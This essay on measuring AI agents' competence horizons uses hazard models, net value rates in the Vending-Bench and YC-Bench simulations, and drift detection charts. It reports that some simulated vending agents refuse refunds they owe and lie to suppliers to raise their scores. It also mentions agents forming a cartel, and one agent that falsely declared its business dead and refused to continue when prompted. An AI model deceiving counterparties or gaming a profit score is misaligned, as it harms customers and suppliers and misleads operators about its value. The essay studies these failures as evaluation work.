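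*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a different kind of error, the decisive error, using a hypothetical change to a failed run. Everything before step t stays the same, a correct action replaces the mistaken one at t, and the later actions adjust. If the run would then succeed, the mistake was decisive. If there are several such mistakes, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

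Suppose the agent orders 1,000 yoghurts on Monday when it meant to order 100. The supplier accepts cancellations until noon on Wednesday, but the agent doesn't cancel. The yoghurts arrive on Friday, and the owner finds out at the end of the month, when the shop can't pay its rent. The decisive error was on Monday, but the shop could still recover until noon on Wednesday, when it entered the unrecoverable set. A competence horizon based on unrecoverable errors therefore ends on Wednesday, and somebody has to work out that date afterwards.

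Locating the error that caused a run to fail is hard. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Zhang and colleagues' dataset, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The definition may be part of the difficulty, because if later actions can be adjusted until they are all correct, fixing even a harmless early slip would turn failure into success. The experts therefore had to judge which mistakes were serious. The best automatic method, using models available by early 2025, found the labelled step 14.2% of the time.

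Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to each run's failure. In 37 of the 88 runs they took from the same dataset, this fault came before the labelled decisive step. Across all their failed runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and a visible failure was 67% of the run. An operator who dates errors by when the failure becomes visible will usually overstate the horizon.

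### Dead ends

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has a concept similar to the unrecoverable set, called a dead-end. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever anyone does next. The paper applies the idea to intensive-care patients with sepsis, for whom the bad outcome was death. It also defines a rescue state, from which a good outcome is certain if somebody makes the right choice at every step, though a patient in one can still die if a doctor chooses badly.

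The test for a dead-end scores death as −1 and every other outcome as 0, regardless of how long the outcome takes to reach. Let V*(s) be the expected score from state s if every later choice is the best one available. Then −V*(s) is the lowest achievable probability of death, and s is a dead-end exactly when V*(s) = −1.

The test also applies to a shop if "death" means that the budget ran out before performance recovered. If the required probability of recovery is 95%, a state is unrecoverable when V*(s) is below −0.05. V*(s) assumes the best possible choices, so for an agent working alone, the calculation should instead use the choices the agent would actually make.

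A patient can be in a dead-end for some time before anyone knows. Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent in a dead-end may wander for a random number of steps before reaching the "death gate". In the hospital records, the values they estimated showed serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the staff intervened.

An environment is ergodic if suitable behaviour eventually leads from any state to any other, so an agent with unlimited time and money could recover from any error. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) points out that learning algorithms with strong exploration guarantees tend to assume ergodicity, although most physical systems would break before the algorithm had explored much. The paper therefore limits the learner to safer behaviour, which *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with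 Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes as letting the agent recover from any state it visits. Even if a shop's environment is ergodic, recovery from an error may take so long that the shop can't pay its rent on time.

### Derailed vending machines

Backlund and Petersson's simulated vending business provides some hard cases. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may derail less often or in different ways.

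In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent assumed an order had arrived because its expected delivery date had come, so restocking failed. The agent wrongly thought that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, declared the business closed, and then noticed that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account. It reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When reminded again to continue, it insisted that the business was dead.

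By its own count, the agent still had $476 of its $500, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. Backlund and Petersson trace most of the derailments they examined to the delivery mix-up, and say a human could have recovered fully by waiting for the delivery email or checking the stock later. This run probably contains no unrecoverable error if a competent operator is available, but for the agent alone it contains one somewhere between the failed restocking and the refusal to go on.

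In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began writing the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them. It continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached its limit. A programmer might have fixed this in minutes by showing it the right format.

The Gemini 2.0 Flash run is hard to classify because the agent recovered after it seemed to have failed. At message 245 the agent announced that its business had failed, and anyone judging the run at message 900 would probably have called it lost. At message 970 it was begging for something to do. It then began to narrate its own situation as a story, and at message 1,081 it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It had the machine filled and made some sales.

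A run that has not recovered yet is a censored observation, so an observer can only judge an error unrecoverable within a set budget. The agent found the clue in the email 836 messages after it announced failure. With a budget of 500 messages, its error was unrecoverable for the agent alone, but with 1,000 it may not have been. A budget in days could give a different result, because the simulated clock moves only when the agent uses a tool. The software also kept reminding the agent to continue, which a real operator's software might not do.

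Even the eventual recovery doesn't show that the agent could recover reliably, because it may have been lucky. In a simulation, an experimenter can save the state at message 900, restart the same agent from it 20 times, and count how often it sells again within the budget. If it did so in 3 of the 20 restarts, the estimated chance of recovery would be 15%. At a required probability of 95%, the state would then count as unrecoverable, even though the agent recovered in one recorded run. The experimenter could then have a person try to recover from the same state with a fixed amount of time and money.

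### The half-life model

The simplest survival curve for unrecoverable errors assumes a constant hazard rate λ. In a short period dt, a fraction λ·dt of the surviving agents fail, so the survival probability is S(t) = e^(−λt). The half-life h is the time at which S reaches one half, which gives h = ln 2 / λ. Substituting this back gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Survival falls to a chosen probability p at time h · log₂(1/p). For an agent with a half-life of 70 days:

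| Chance of no unrecoverable error | Share of the half-life | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 70 days |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 23 days |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 11 days |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 1 day |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 2.4 hours |

An operator who needs 99% confidence can therefore leave this agent alone for only a day. Under a constant hazard, an agent that has run for a year is as likely to make an unrecoverable error tomorrow as one that started this morning.

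Toby Ord proposed this model for AI agents in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, 2025). He measured t as the time a task takes a human. If a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task, doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

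Ord drew one-parameter exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curves, better for some agents and worse for others, though he did not run a formal test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant hazard would give a ratio of 0.32.

The constant-hazard model fitted the human contractors less well. About half of them succeeded on tasks of 1.5 hours, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. A constant hazard would halve the success rate every 1.5 hours, leaving 0.4% at 12 hours. Ord's essay gives the prediction as 6.25% because it halves the rate each time the task length doubles, so the gap between the prediction and the contractors' results is larger than the essay suggests. Either people become less likely to fail as they go on, or the contractors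 differed in ability.

An operator can use Ord's formula to estimate the time to an agent's first unrecoverable error, but not his half-lives, because they are based on failures that may be recoverable. A failed METR task may need only a small correction to pass, and a shop can usually stay open after the agent fails at one of its duties.

### Does the hazard stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ determines whether the hazard falls over time (κ below 1), stays constant (κ equal to 1) or rises (κ above 1). κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard.

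The difference matters most far from the median. For two agents that both have a median survival of 100 days:

| | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% survive for | 1.5 days | 2 hours |
| 80% survive for | 32 days | 15 days |
| Still running at 400 days | 6% | 20% |

If the hazard falls, an operator should watch a new agent closely and be reluctant to replace an old one. If it rises, regular restarts may help.

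However, the hazard can fall across a group without falling for any member. Suppose half the shops in a group are difficult, with a 50% weekly chance of an unrecoverable error, and half are easy, with a 2% chance. The group's hazard falls from 26% in week 1 to about 5% in week 5 because most of the difficult shops have already had an unrecoverable error by then, while each remaining agent's weekly risk is unchanged.

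Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can be produced by tasks whose hazard falls, tasks whose hazard rises, or a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards. Better curve fitting can't distinguish these cases, but repeated runs of the same task might.

Zhao's test finds the task length at which a single run succeeds as often as two runs of a one-hour task both succeed. Two runs of a task accumulate twice the hazard of one, so if the hazard is constant and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, that length should be two hours. It should be longer if the hazard falls during a task and shorter if it rises. For the median frontier model, it was about 79 minutes in METR's older data release and 86 minutes in the newer one, which points towards a rising hazard.

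Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any of the models. For all five frontier models in the older release, the 95% intervals included only rising hazards, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. The results for the newer release are less clear. Zhao could make the same comparison for five of its frontier models, and the intervals included only rising hazards for three of them. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, this result disappeared for all ten models.

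The test also assumes that an hour-long task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder in ways that human completion time doesn't capture, they would produce the same pattern. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, which Zhao then checked. The claim that a single curve can't settle the question rests on older results in survival analysis and seems much safer than the claim that the hazard rises.

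METR's data may not reflect a hazard at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, and claims to explain the data about as well as a hazard model does. On this account, an agent fails a long task because the task is too hard for it, not because it has more time to make a mistake. The data would then be nearly irrelevant to running a vending machine, where the agent has thousands of duties and all of them are easy.

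Tests of fit haven't shown which curve is right. METR (2026) tested how well several curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under METR's curve, and that the data can't show which is right.

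For an ongoing role, it makes more sense to follow agents over time and record when the first unrecoverable error happens. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, an agent's first decision to end its episode by making a claim. It treats agents that reach the 20-step limit as censored and lets each step have its own hazard, without assuming that the hazard rises or falls. The same method would work for unrecoverable errors if enough of them occurred.

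### A year without an error

Suppose an agent runs a shop for 365 days and makes no unrecoverable error. If the hazard is constant and the mean time to an error is m days, the chance of such a year is e^(−365/m). This equals 5% when m = 365 / ln 20, or about 122 days, so a clean year shows only that the mean is above that figure, at 95% confidence. An agent with a mean of 122 days would have a half-life of 84 days and a 95% chance of an unrecoverable error in the following year.

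An operator who wants to establish a given mean needs a clean run about three times as long. Showing a mean of one year takes three clean years, and showing a 99% chance of getting through any given year takes about 300. A year with one unrecoverable error, after which the owner starts again with a new shop, shows only that the mean is above about 77 days.

An operator can shorten the wait by running many shops at once, since 300 agents could in principle supply 300 agent-years in one year. But if they all use the same model, a single change in a supplier's order form might ruin many of them in the same week, so they would provide much less evidence than 300 independent agents. None of them would have run for longer than a year, so the operator would not learn whether the hazard rises in the second year. An agent can also avoid unrecoverable errors because it hardly did anything.

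## Net value produced per period

An agent that runs a shop but does almost nothing still loses its owner money every week, because the owner has to pay for computing time and rent. The net value rate includes this loss because it averages value minus all costs over the long run.

### The long-run average

The exact definition comes from the theory of Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a role as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the chance of moving to each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. If the agent produces value v_t in week t at cost c_t, its net value that week is n_t = v_t − c_t. The net value rate is

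g = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · E[n₁ + n₂ + … + n_T]

where E is the average over everything that could happen by chance.

One-off gains and losses don't affect g, because they approach zero when divided by an ever larger T. They still matter to the owner, so a separate quantity called the bias, h(s), accounts for them and depends on the starting state s. For large T, the expected total is about g·T + h(s).

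Suppose agent C loses $50 a week for four weeks while it learns what sells, then earns $100 a week. Its total after T weeks is 100T − 600, so g is $100 and h is −$600 (the $200 it lost plus the $400 it would have earned at its later rate). Agent D earns $80 a week from the start. C has the higher long-run rate, but D's total is higher until week 30. If the owner's lease runs out in six months, she should choose D.

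The state of the shop at the end of a period matters too. The expected average over w weeks is g + (h(start) − h(end)) / w, where g is the agent's long-run weekly rate and h is the relative value of the shop's state. Selling off $1,000 of stock without replacing it adds $250 a week to a four-week average but only $19 a week to a one-year average. A short period is therefore a worse measure of the agent's rate, because the average depends more on changes in stock.

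### What to subtract

A weekly account for a shop agent might look like this:

| Item | Per week |
|---|---|
| Sales, less stock and rent | $500 |
| Computation | −$40 |
| Supervision: 3 hours of the owner's time at $30 | −$90 |
| Damage: a spoiled $600 delivery about every 12 weeks | −$50 |
| Harm to third parties | −$20 |
| Net value | $300 |

Supervision includes the hours the owner spends checking work that turns out to be fine, which an intervention log would not record. It also includes hired help. For example, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) notes that agents running its real vending machines can ask the company to restock the machines for a fee.

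Damage is hard to count because it is often rare and large. This agent spoils nothing in 11 weeks out of 12, so an owner who looks at only one of those weeks will think it earns $350. She should charge any damage to the week of the error, even if she discovers it late or the bill arrives months afterwards.

Harm to third parties appears in the shop's accounts only if someone sues or stops buying. When an agent refuses a $10 refund that the shop owes, the shop has $10 more and the customer has $10 less, so the refusal creates no value. Some models in the vending simulations discussed below refuse refunds and lie to suppliers, which raises their scores.

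### Compared with what?

The agent adds the difference between the shop's net value with the agent and without it, over the same weeks and in the same market. If the shop nets $300 a week with the agent but would net $280 under almost anyone because it is next to a railway station, the agent adds only about $20 a week.

Last year's accounts are a poor guide to what would have happened without the agent, because a new office block or a bad summer can change sales more than a manager can. An owner with twenty similar shops can get a better estimate by having the agent run ten of them, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups, but an owner with only one shop has to guess because there is no comparison group.

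"Without the agent" could also mean that the owner closes the shop, runs it herself, hires a manager, uses a simple reordering program or switches to another AI model. Whether she should keep the agent depends on how it compares with the best of these alternatives, after subtracting that alternative's wages, fees and supervision.

### Turning a rate into a horizon

Net value per period is a rate, so it does not show how long an agent stays competent. An agent that nets $300 a week for a month and then collapses has the same rate over that month as one that keeps it up for ten years. To get a competence horizon from the rate, the owner needs a minimum acceptable rate and a window over which to measure it.

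The minimum, m, is the cost of passing up the best replacement, meaning the net value per week that the replacement would have produced. The window is the number of weeks, w, over which she averages. At the end of week t the rolling average is

A_w(t) = (n_{t−w+1} + … + n_t) / w

and the horizon is the longest unbroken run of weeks in which A_w(t) stays above m. If the average is still above m when observation ends, the run is censored.

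Suppose the best replacement would net $180 a week. The agent nets $300 a week in weeks 1 to 13, then $100 in weeks 14 to 17 because a supplier has closed. It finds another supplier and nets $300 again in weeks 18 to 30. From week 31 to the end of the year it nets $100, this time because it has stopped adjusting its prices.

| Window | Lowest average caused by the supplier's closure | Weeks with an average above $180 | Horizon |
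|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $100 | 4–15 and 19–32 | 14 weeks |
| 13 weeks | $238 | 13–37 | 25 weeks |

The same agent with the same accounts has a horizon of 14 weeks if its value is averaged over four weeks, and 25 if it is averaged over thirteen. The longer window averages out the temporary slump, which seems right, since a replacement would have earned the owner only $80 a week more for four weeks and then $120 a week less. But the longer window is slower to show the permanent decline. The agent fell behind the replacement in week 31, which the four-week average shows in week 33 and the thirteen-week average in week 38. The extra five weeks of delay cost the owner $400.

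Luck also affects short windows more. If weekly net value averages $240 with a standard deviation of $150, and weeks are independent and normally distributed, a four-week average will be below $180 about 21% of the time and a thirteen-week average about 7% of the time.

A sensible window length depends on how noisy the role's weekly results are and how much time and money it takes to switch managers. An owner who needs a month and $2,000 to install a replacement, for example, shouldn't react to one bad fortnight. She should fix the window before seeing the data, because in this case the choice nearly doubles the horizon.

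If the owner had acted on the four-week average, she would have replaced the agent in week 16, and the 14-week run that set its horizon would never have happened.

### A simulated year in dollars

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* comes closest to a public test of net value in an ongoing role. It keeps the starting money and daily fee of Backlund and Petersson's simulated vending business. Each run lasts one simulated year instead of a fixed number of messages, but ends early if the agent goes bankrupt.

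The new version is also a harder business to run. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close, and customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. Running the business for a year takes the agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The only score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Unsold stock no longer counts, so an agent that understands the rules should run down its stock in December, even though whoever took over a real shop would need stock to sell.

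By early 2026, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 was averaging just over $8,000, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. The best score has nearly doubled since then:

| Model | Average final balance | Gain per week | Share of human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | $96 | 9% |
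| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $145 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $201 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $205 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $289 | 25% |

The last column uses Andon Labs' estimate, reported by the research organisation Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year. The figure is not a record of a person running the machine, and it does not subtract a manager's wages. At $20 an hour, a full-time manager would cost about $40,000, which would still leave more than Astra nets. A manager who needed only five hours a week would cost about $5,200.

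Press reports disagree about what the Opus 5 figure measures. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes $11,182 as the result of a year of competition with other agents. Andon Labs lists $11,181.87 for Opus 5 on its single-player leaderboard, so the figure comes from the version without rivals. Andon Labs separately publishes results for a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. The broken truces that TechRepublic also describes could only have come from the Arena.

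Competition lowers the scores considerably. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three models that ran six times alone and then played four games against one another:

| Model | Alone | Against the other two | API cost per simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | $104 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | not stated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | $476 |

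GPT-6 Sol made 27% less with rivals present, and Opus 5.5 made 12% less. The rate of net value therefore depends on the market as well as the agent. An operator who puts the same model in a location with two competitors shouldn't expect it to match its leaderboard figure.

These scores date from September 2026. Companies have released newer models since then, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests two of them on tasks from Epoch AI's office.

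Small differences between scores may be noise. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs reports a margin of ±$2,094 for the Opus 5 average. The rise from Gemini 3 Pro to Astra is far too large to be noise. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the scores of successive leaders, and it rises by $822 a month. At that rate, Astra's successors would need almost five years to reach $63,000, though the trend may not stay linear.

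Andon Labs points out that GPT-6 Sol gets 93% of Astra's score for an eighth of the price. A year with Astra costs $810 in API fees, the charges for using the model. That ratio favors Sol, but the operator keeps the difference between income and cost. If simulated dollars were real, Astra would still finish $381 ahead of Sol after subtracting each model's fees, which is close to a tie given the noise in these averages.

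Subtracting the API fees may also count computation twice. An online summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens in the agent's instructions. If the simulation deducts this charge from the balance, the scores already include a price for computation. Andon Labs gives 60 to 100 million output tokens for a typical run, so the charge would come to $6,000 to $10,000 a year, far more than the real API fees.

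The final balance doesn't show when the agent earned its money, so it can't provide a horizon. Andon Labs also charts each model's balance over the year, and the slope of that line over four or thirteen weeks gives the rolling average needed to calculate a horizon. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year. If their income is just as steady, a year is too short to measure their horizons, which are censored at 12 months.

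### A simulated startup

In Vending-Bench 2, a bad price usually shows in the next day's sales. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a startup in which decisions take longer to show results. The agent runs the company for a simulated year with $200,000, a fixed staff of eight, and six possible clients. It chooses contracts, assigns staff and decides when to advance the clock. The reward for each step is the net change in the company's funds, which is n_t as defined above, but without subtracting the costs of computation and supervision.

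Each completed contract raises the wages of everyone who worked on it, so payroll only grows. Completed work also builds a client's trust, which can halve the work needed on that client's later contracts. About a third of clients are dishonest. They offer good pay, but once the agent accepts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes nearly impossible to meet. The agent has to spot them from its record of failures, but it can see only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notebook.

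He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and the remaining seven ended below the $200,000 they started with. The top three rarely accepted contracts from dishonest clients, and they used the notebook and inspected contracts more than most of the others.

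The models' results diverged only after about 60 days, when concentrating on one or two clients became profitable. Measuring only the first four weeks would have shown little difference between a model heading for a million dollars and one heading for bankruptcy. Because the successful companies were still growing, an average over the whole year probably understates what they were earning by December.

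Whether a result is good depends on what it is compared with. If closing the company cost nothing, an owner who closed it on the first day would keep $200,000 and beat seven of the 12 models. Leaving it open and idle would be much worse, because payroll starts at about $47,000 a month, taking the middle of each salary range, and the money would run out at the fifth payday. The paper also provides a simple program for comparison, which always takes the best-paid contract available and puts all eight employees on it. A language model has to beat that program to justify its API fees.

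API fees averaged $86 a run for Opus 4.6 and under $8 for GLM-5. He et al. rank the models by revenue per dollar of API cost, which puts Kimi-K2.5 first, and consider this ranking relevant to practical use. It would be for someone who could run as many startups as they could afford, but an owner with only one would pay $84 more per run for Opus 4.6 than for Kimi-K2.5 and get about three times the return.

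An operator should take these figures from the bank, not from the agent. In one failed run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped updating its notebook, which still listed the balance as $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

### A good average and a bankrupt shop

Kimi-K2.5 made a profit on average, but one of its three companies went bankrupt. The average might satisfy an investor with a thousand such companies, but not necessarily an owner whose only company could be the one that fails.

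The average result can be much higher than the typical one when an agent keeps staking everything it has. Suppose an agent puts a shop's whole balance into one product each month, and the balance is equally likely to rise by 60% or halve. The average balance grows by 5% a month, since (1.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.05, so a large group of shops that start with $500 will average $898 each after a year. But a shop with six good months and six bad ones ends with $131. About 81% of the shops end the year with less than they started with, and a few very lucky ones pull up the average. If the shops also had bills to pay, many of the less lucky ones would close before the end of the year.

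The geometric mean shows this problem. For one good month and one bad month, it is √(1.6 × 0.5) = 0.89, a loss of 11% a month, which is the average rate at which a single shop will shrink over a long period. Andon Labs lets readers of its leaderboard switch between arithmetic and geometric means. If four runs end with $10,000 and a fifth with $10, the arithmetic mean is $8,002 and the geometric mean is $2,512. A single run that ends at zero makes the geometric mean zero, so it is simpler to report the arithmetic mean and the share of runs that went bankrupt.

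Showing only successful runs hides the runs that end in ruin. *CEO-Bench* (2026), which simulates a startup for 500 days, includes a chart of cash on hand over time in each model's best run. Such a chart can show what a model is capable of, but an owner can't choose which run they get.

Three or five runs are too few to estimate the risk of bankruptcy precisely. One bankruptcy in three runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true chance anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Opus 4.6 had no bankruptcies in three runs, but its true chance could still be as high as 63%.

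The formula for g also has trouble with bankruptcy. If an agent has even a 0.1% chance each week of ruining the shop for good, ruin is certain eventually, and after that the shop earns nothing forever. The long-run average is then zero for a good agent and a poor one alike. One solution is to assume that the owner replaces the shop each time:

g = (expected net value over one shop's life − cost of replacing the shop) / expected life of the shop

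If an agent nets $300 a week, a shop lasts 100 weeks on average and a new one costs $12,000, then g is ($30,000 − $12,000) / 100, or $180 a week. The replacement in the earlier example would also have netted $180 a week, so the agent has no advantage over it once the risk of ruin is included.

An owner who can't afford a second shop should set a limit on the chance of ruin within, say, a year, and compare net value rates only among agents that stay under it, rather than use this formula.

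### Work without a price

The shop records the value of its sales in dollars, but a system administrator has no sales to record. When the job goes well, nobody notices, because the servers stay up and nobody breaks in.

Sometimes an operator can calculate net value without pricing what the agent produces. If an outside contractor would maintain the servers to the same standard for $1,500 a month, and an agent does it for $1,000 including supervision, the agent adds $500 a month, whatever the servers are worth. This works only if both meet the same standard, which is hard to establish when failures are rare.

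The operator may have to estimate what failures cost. Suppose the servers were down for five hours a month before the agent took over and are down for one hour now, and that the change is due to the agent, which costs $1,000 a month. If an hour of outage costs $800, the agent prevents $3,200 of losses and nets $2,200 a month. If it costs $100, the agent nets −$600. Whether the agent is worth its cost therefore depends on the hourly figure, which is the operator's guess.

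The agent's break-even price is often easier to calculate. Here it is $1,000 divided by four hours, or $250 per hour. The operator may not know whether an outage costs $800 or $3,000 an hour, but she probably knows whether it costs more than $250.

The prevention of rare disasters is much harder to value. Suppose a company without the agent has a 10% chance each year of a break-in that would cost $500,000, and the agent cuts the chance to 5%. That reduction is worth $25,000 a year, perhaps more than everything else the agent does. But confirming it at the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power) would take data from more than 400 company-years with the agent and as many without it. Most operators will therefore have to assume a figure for this part of the net value rate.

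An administrator agent that stops installing security updates will seem to have improved, because it uses less computing time and causes fewer interruptions. Without having to put a price on the missed updates, the operator can catch this by counting the machines that are missing updates each week and comparing the count with what was normal in the agent's first months.

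## Drift from a steady-state baseline

A system administrator agent that used to leave about two machines a week without their security updates, and now leaves nine, has probably drifted. The drift horizon is the time until performance leaves its baseline, and stays away from it, by more than ordinary variation explains. Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Choose a quantity that the role produces regularly, such as a shop's daily sales.
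2. Discard the start-up period. An agent that is still looking for suppliers sells less than it will later, so including those weeks would set the baseline too low.
3. Estimate the mean and standard deviation over a reference period of steady running. If Saturdays are always busy, compare Saturdays with Saturdays.
4. Before seeing any later data, set a threshold for how large a departure counts.
5. When performance crosses the threshold, work out when the departure began.

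Timing starts at the end of the reference period, because no departure from the baseline can be detected before then. If observation ends without a departure, the record is censored.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Suppose a shop agent sells an average of 40 items a day during the reference period, with a standard deviation of 8. An alarm could be set to go off on any day when sales are more than three standard deviations below that average, which here means under 16. But if the agent's average fell to 32, the alarm would go off only about once in 44 days, and the owner could lose 350 sales before it did.

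The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in *Continuous inspection schemes* (1954). Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean explain its advantage: a check on single days throws away recent history, while a running total lets small, persistent shortfalls add up. To detect a fall, Page's cumulative-sum chart updates its total S each day by the rule

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (μ − k − x_t))

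where x_t is the day's sales, μ is the baseline mean and k is a slack that absorbs small shortfalls. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. With a slack of 4 and a threshold of 40, a day's sales below 36 raise the total by the shortfall, and sales above 36 lower it, though never below zero. If average sales fall to 32, the total grows by about 4 a day and reaches 40 after about ten days.

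In this example, the agent's average falls to 32 on day 61:

| Day | Sales | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 43 | 0 |
| 59 | 33 | 3 |
| 60 | 41 | 0 |
| 61 | 30 | 6 |
| 62 | 35 | 7 |
| 63 | 27 | 16 |
| 64 | 38 | 14 |
| 65 | 31 | 19 |
| 66 | 24 | 31 |
| 67 | 36 | 31 |
| 68 | 33 | 34 |
| 69 | 37 | 33 |
| 70 | 29 | 40 (alarm) |

No single day looks alarming, and on day 64 the agent sells nearly its old average. The total was last zero on day 60, so the best estimate is that the departure from the baseline began on day 61. The drift horizon is therefore 60 days, although 70 days passed before the alarm.

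The threshold can also be read as a strength of evidence. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses Page's chart to find the point where a model's reasoning becomes confident, and it gives a more general version of the rule. Each observation adds the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before. For normally distributed sales and a fall from 40 to 32, that logarithm is (36 − x)/8, one eighth of what the shop's chart adds. When the shop's total reaches 40, the sales since it was last zero are e⁵, or about 148, times as probable under an average of 32 as under an average of 40.

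### Subtracting the false alarms

Bad luck also raises the total, and eventually it will reach any threshold. The average run length is the average number of observations before an alarm. If sales are independent from day to day and normally distributed, this chart has the following average run lengths:

| True average sales | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|
| 40 (no drift) | about 930 days |
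| 38 | about 140 days |
| 36 | 38 days |
| 32 | 10 days |
| 24 | 4 days |

An agent that never drifts would therefore appear to have a drift horizon of about two and a half years. Lowering the threshold from 40 to 32 would detect a loss of eight sales a day about two days sooner, but false alarms would occur about every 340 days.

An operator with many shops can estimate the number of false alarms and subtract it from the total. Suppose 20 agents run for a year, a total of 7,300 agent-days, and their charts raise 20 alarms. Dividing the agent-days by the alarms gives a mean drift horizon of 365 days. But at an average of one false alarm per 930 agent-days, about eight of those alarms would have occurred without any drift. The other twelve or so imply a mean of about 600 days. This correction works only for the group, because the operator still can't tell which alarms were false.

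The 930-day figure also depends on the owner knowing the true baseline. If she estimates it from two weeks of sales, an error of two sales a day is common (the standard error is 8/√14, or 2.1). A baseline two sales too high would cut the time between false alarms to about 140 days. Tracking more quantities also makes false alarms more frequent. Twelve independent charts like this one would together produce one about every 78 days.

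### Results, behaviour and goals

An operator could track the agent's results, such as sales, or its behaviour, such as how often it emails suppliers. She could also try to measure whether it is still pursuing the goal she gave it. These three can drift separately, and drift in one is weak evidence about the others.

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B in 100-turn conversations that required tracking something like a budget or the stock in several warehouses. Each turn reported new events and asked a question with one exact answer. The models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell just as far in conversations where difficulty stayed the same, so harder questions can't explain the drop. In conversations that stayed easy, accuracy was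 10% to 14% over turns 21 to 100. When a program gave the models the correct current figures in place of the conversation so far, they scored 82% to 86%.

These are not the strongest models. Şenol also tried a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, but the questions were too easy for it to give useful results. Still, the pattern is a problem for any baseline. An operator who discarded the first 20 turns as start-up would have recorded a baseline of about 10% and seen hardly any drift from it. If she had kept those turns, her reference period would have included the decline.

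Şenol also tested Page's chart and four other detectors. In simulations that allowed false alarms in 5% of conversations, accuracy had to drop by about 50 percentage points for a single conversation to give an 80% chance of catching the fall within 33 turns. Pooling six conversations reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. An operator with one agent may therefore miss moderate drift, at least when each observation is only a right or wrong answer.

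An agent's behaviour is easier to record than its results, but it can appear sound while the results get much worse. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had come to reason consistently from the same wrong account of the figures. A monitor that treats more consistent answers as better would have recorded an improvement.

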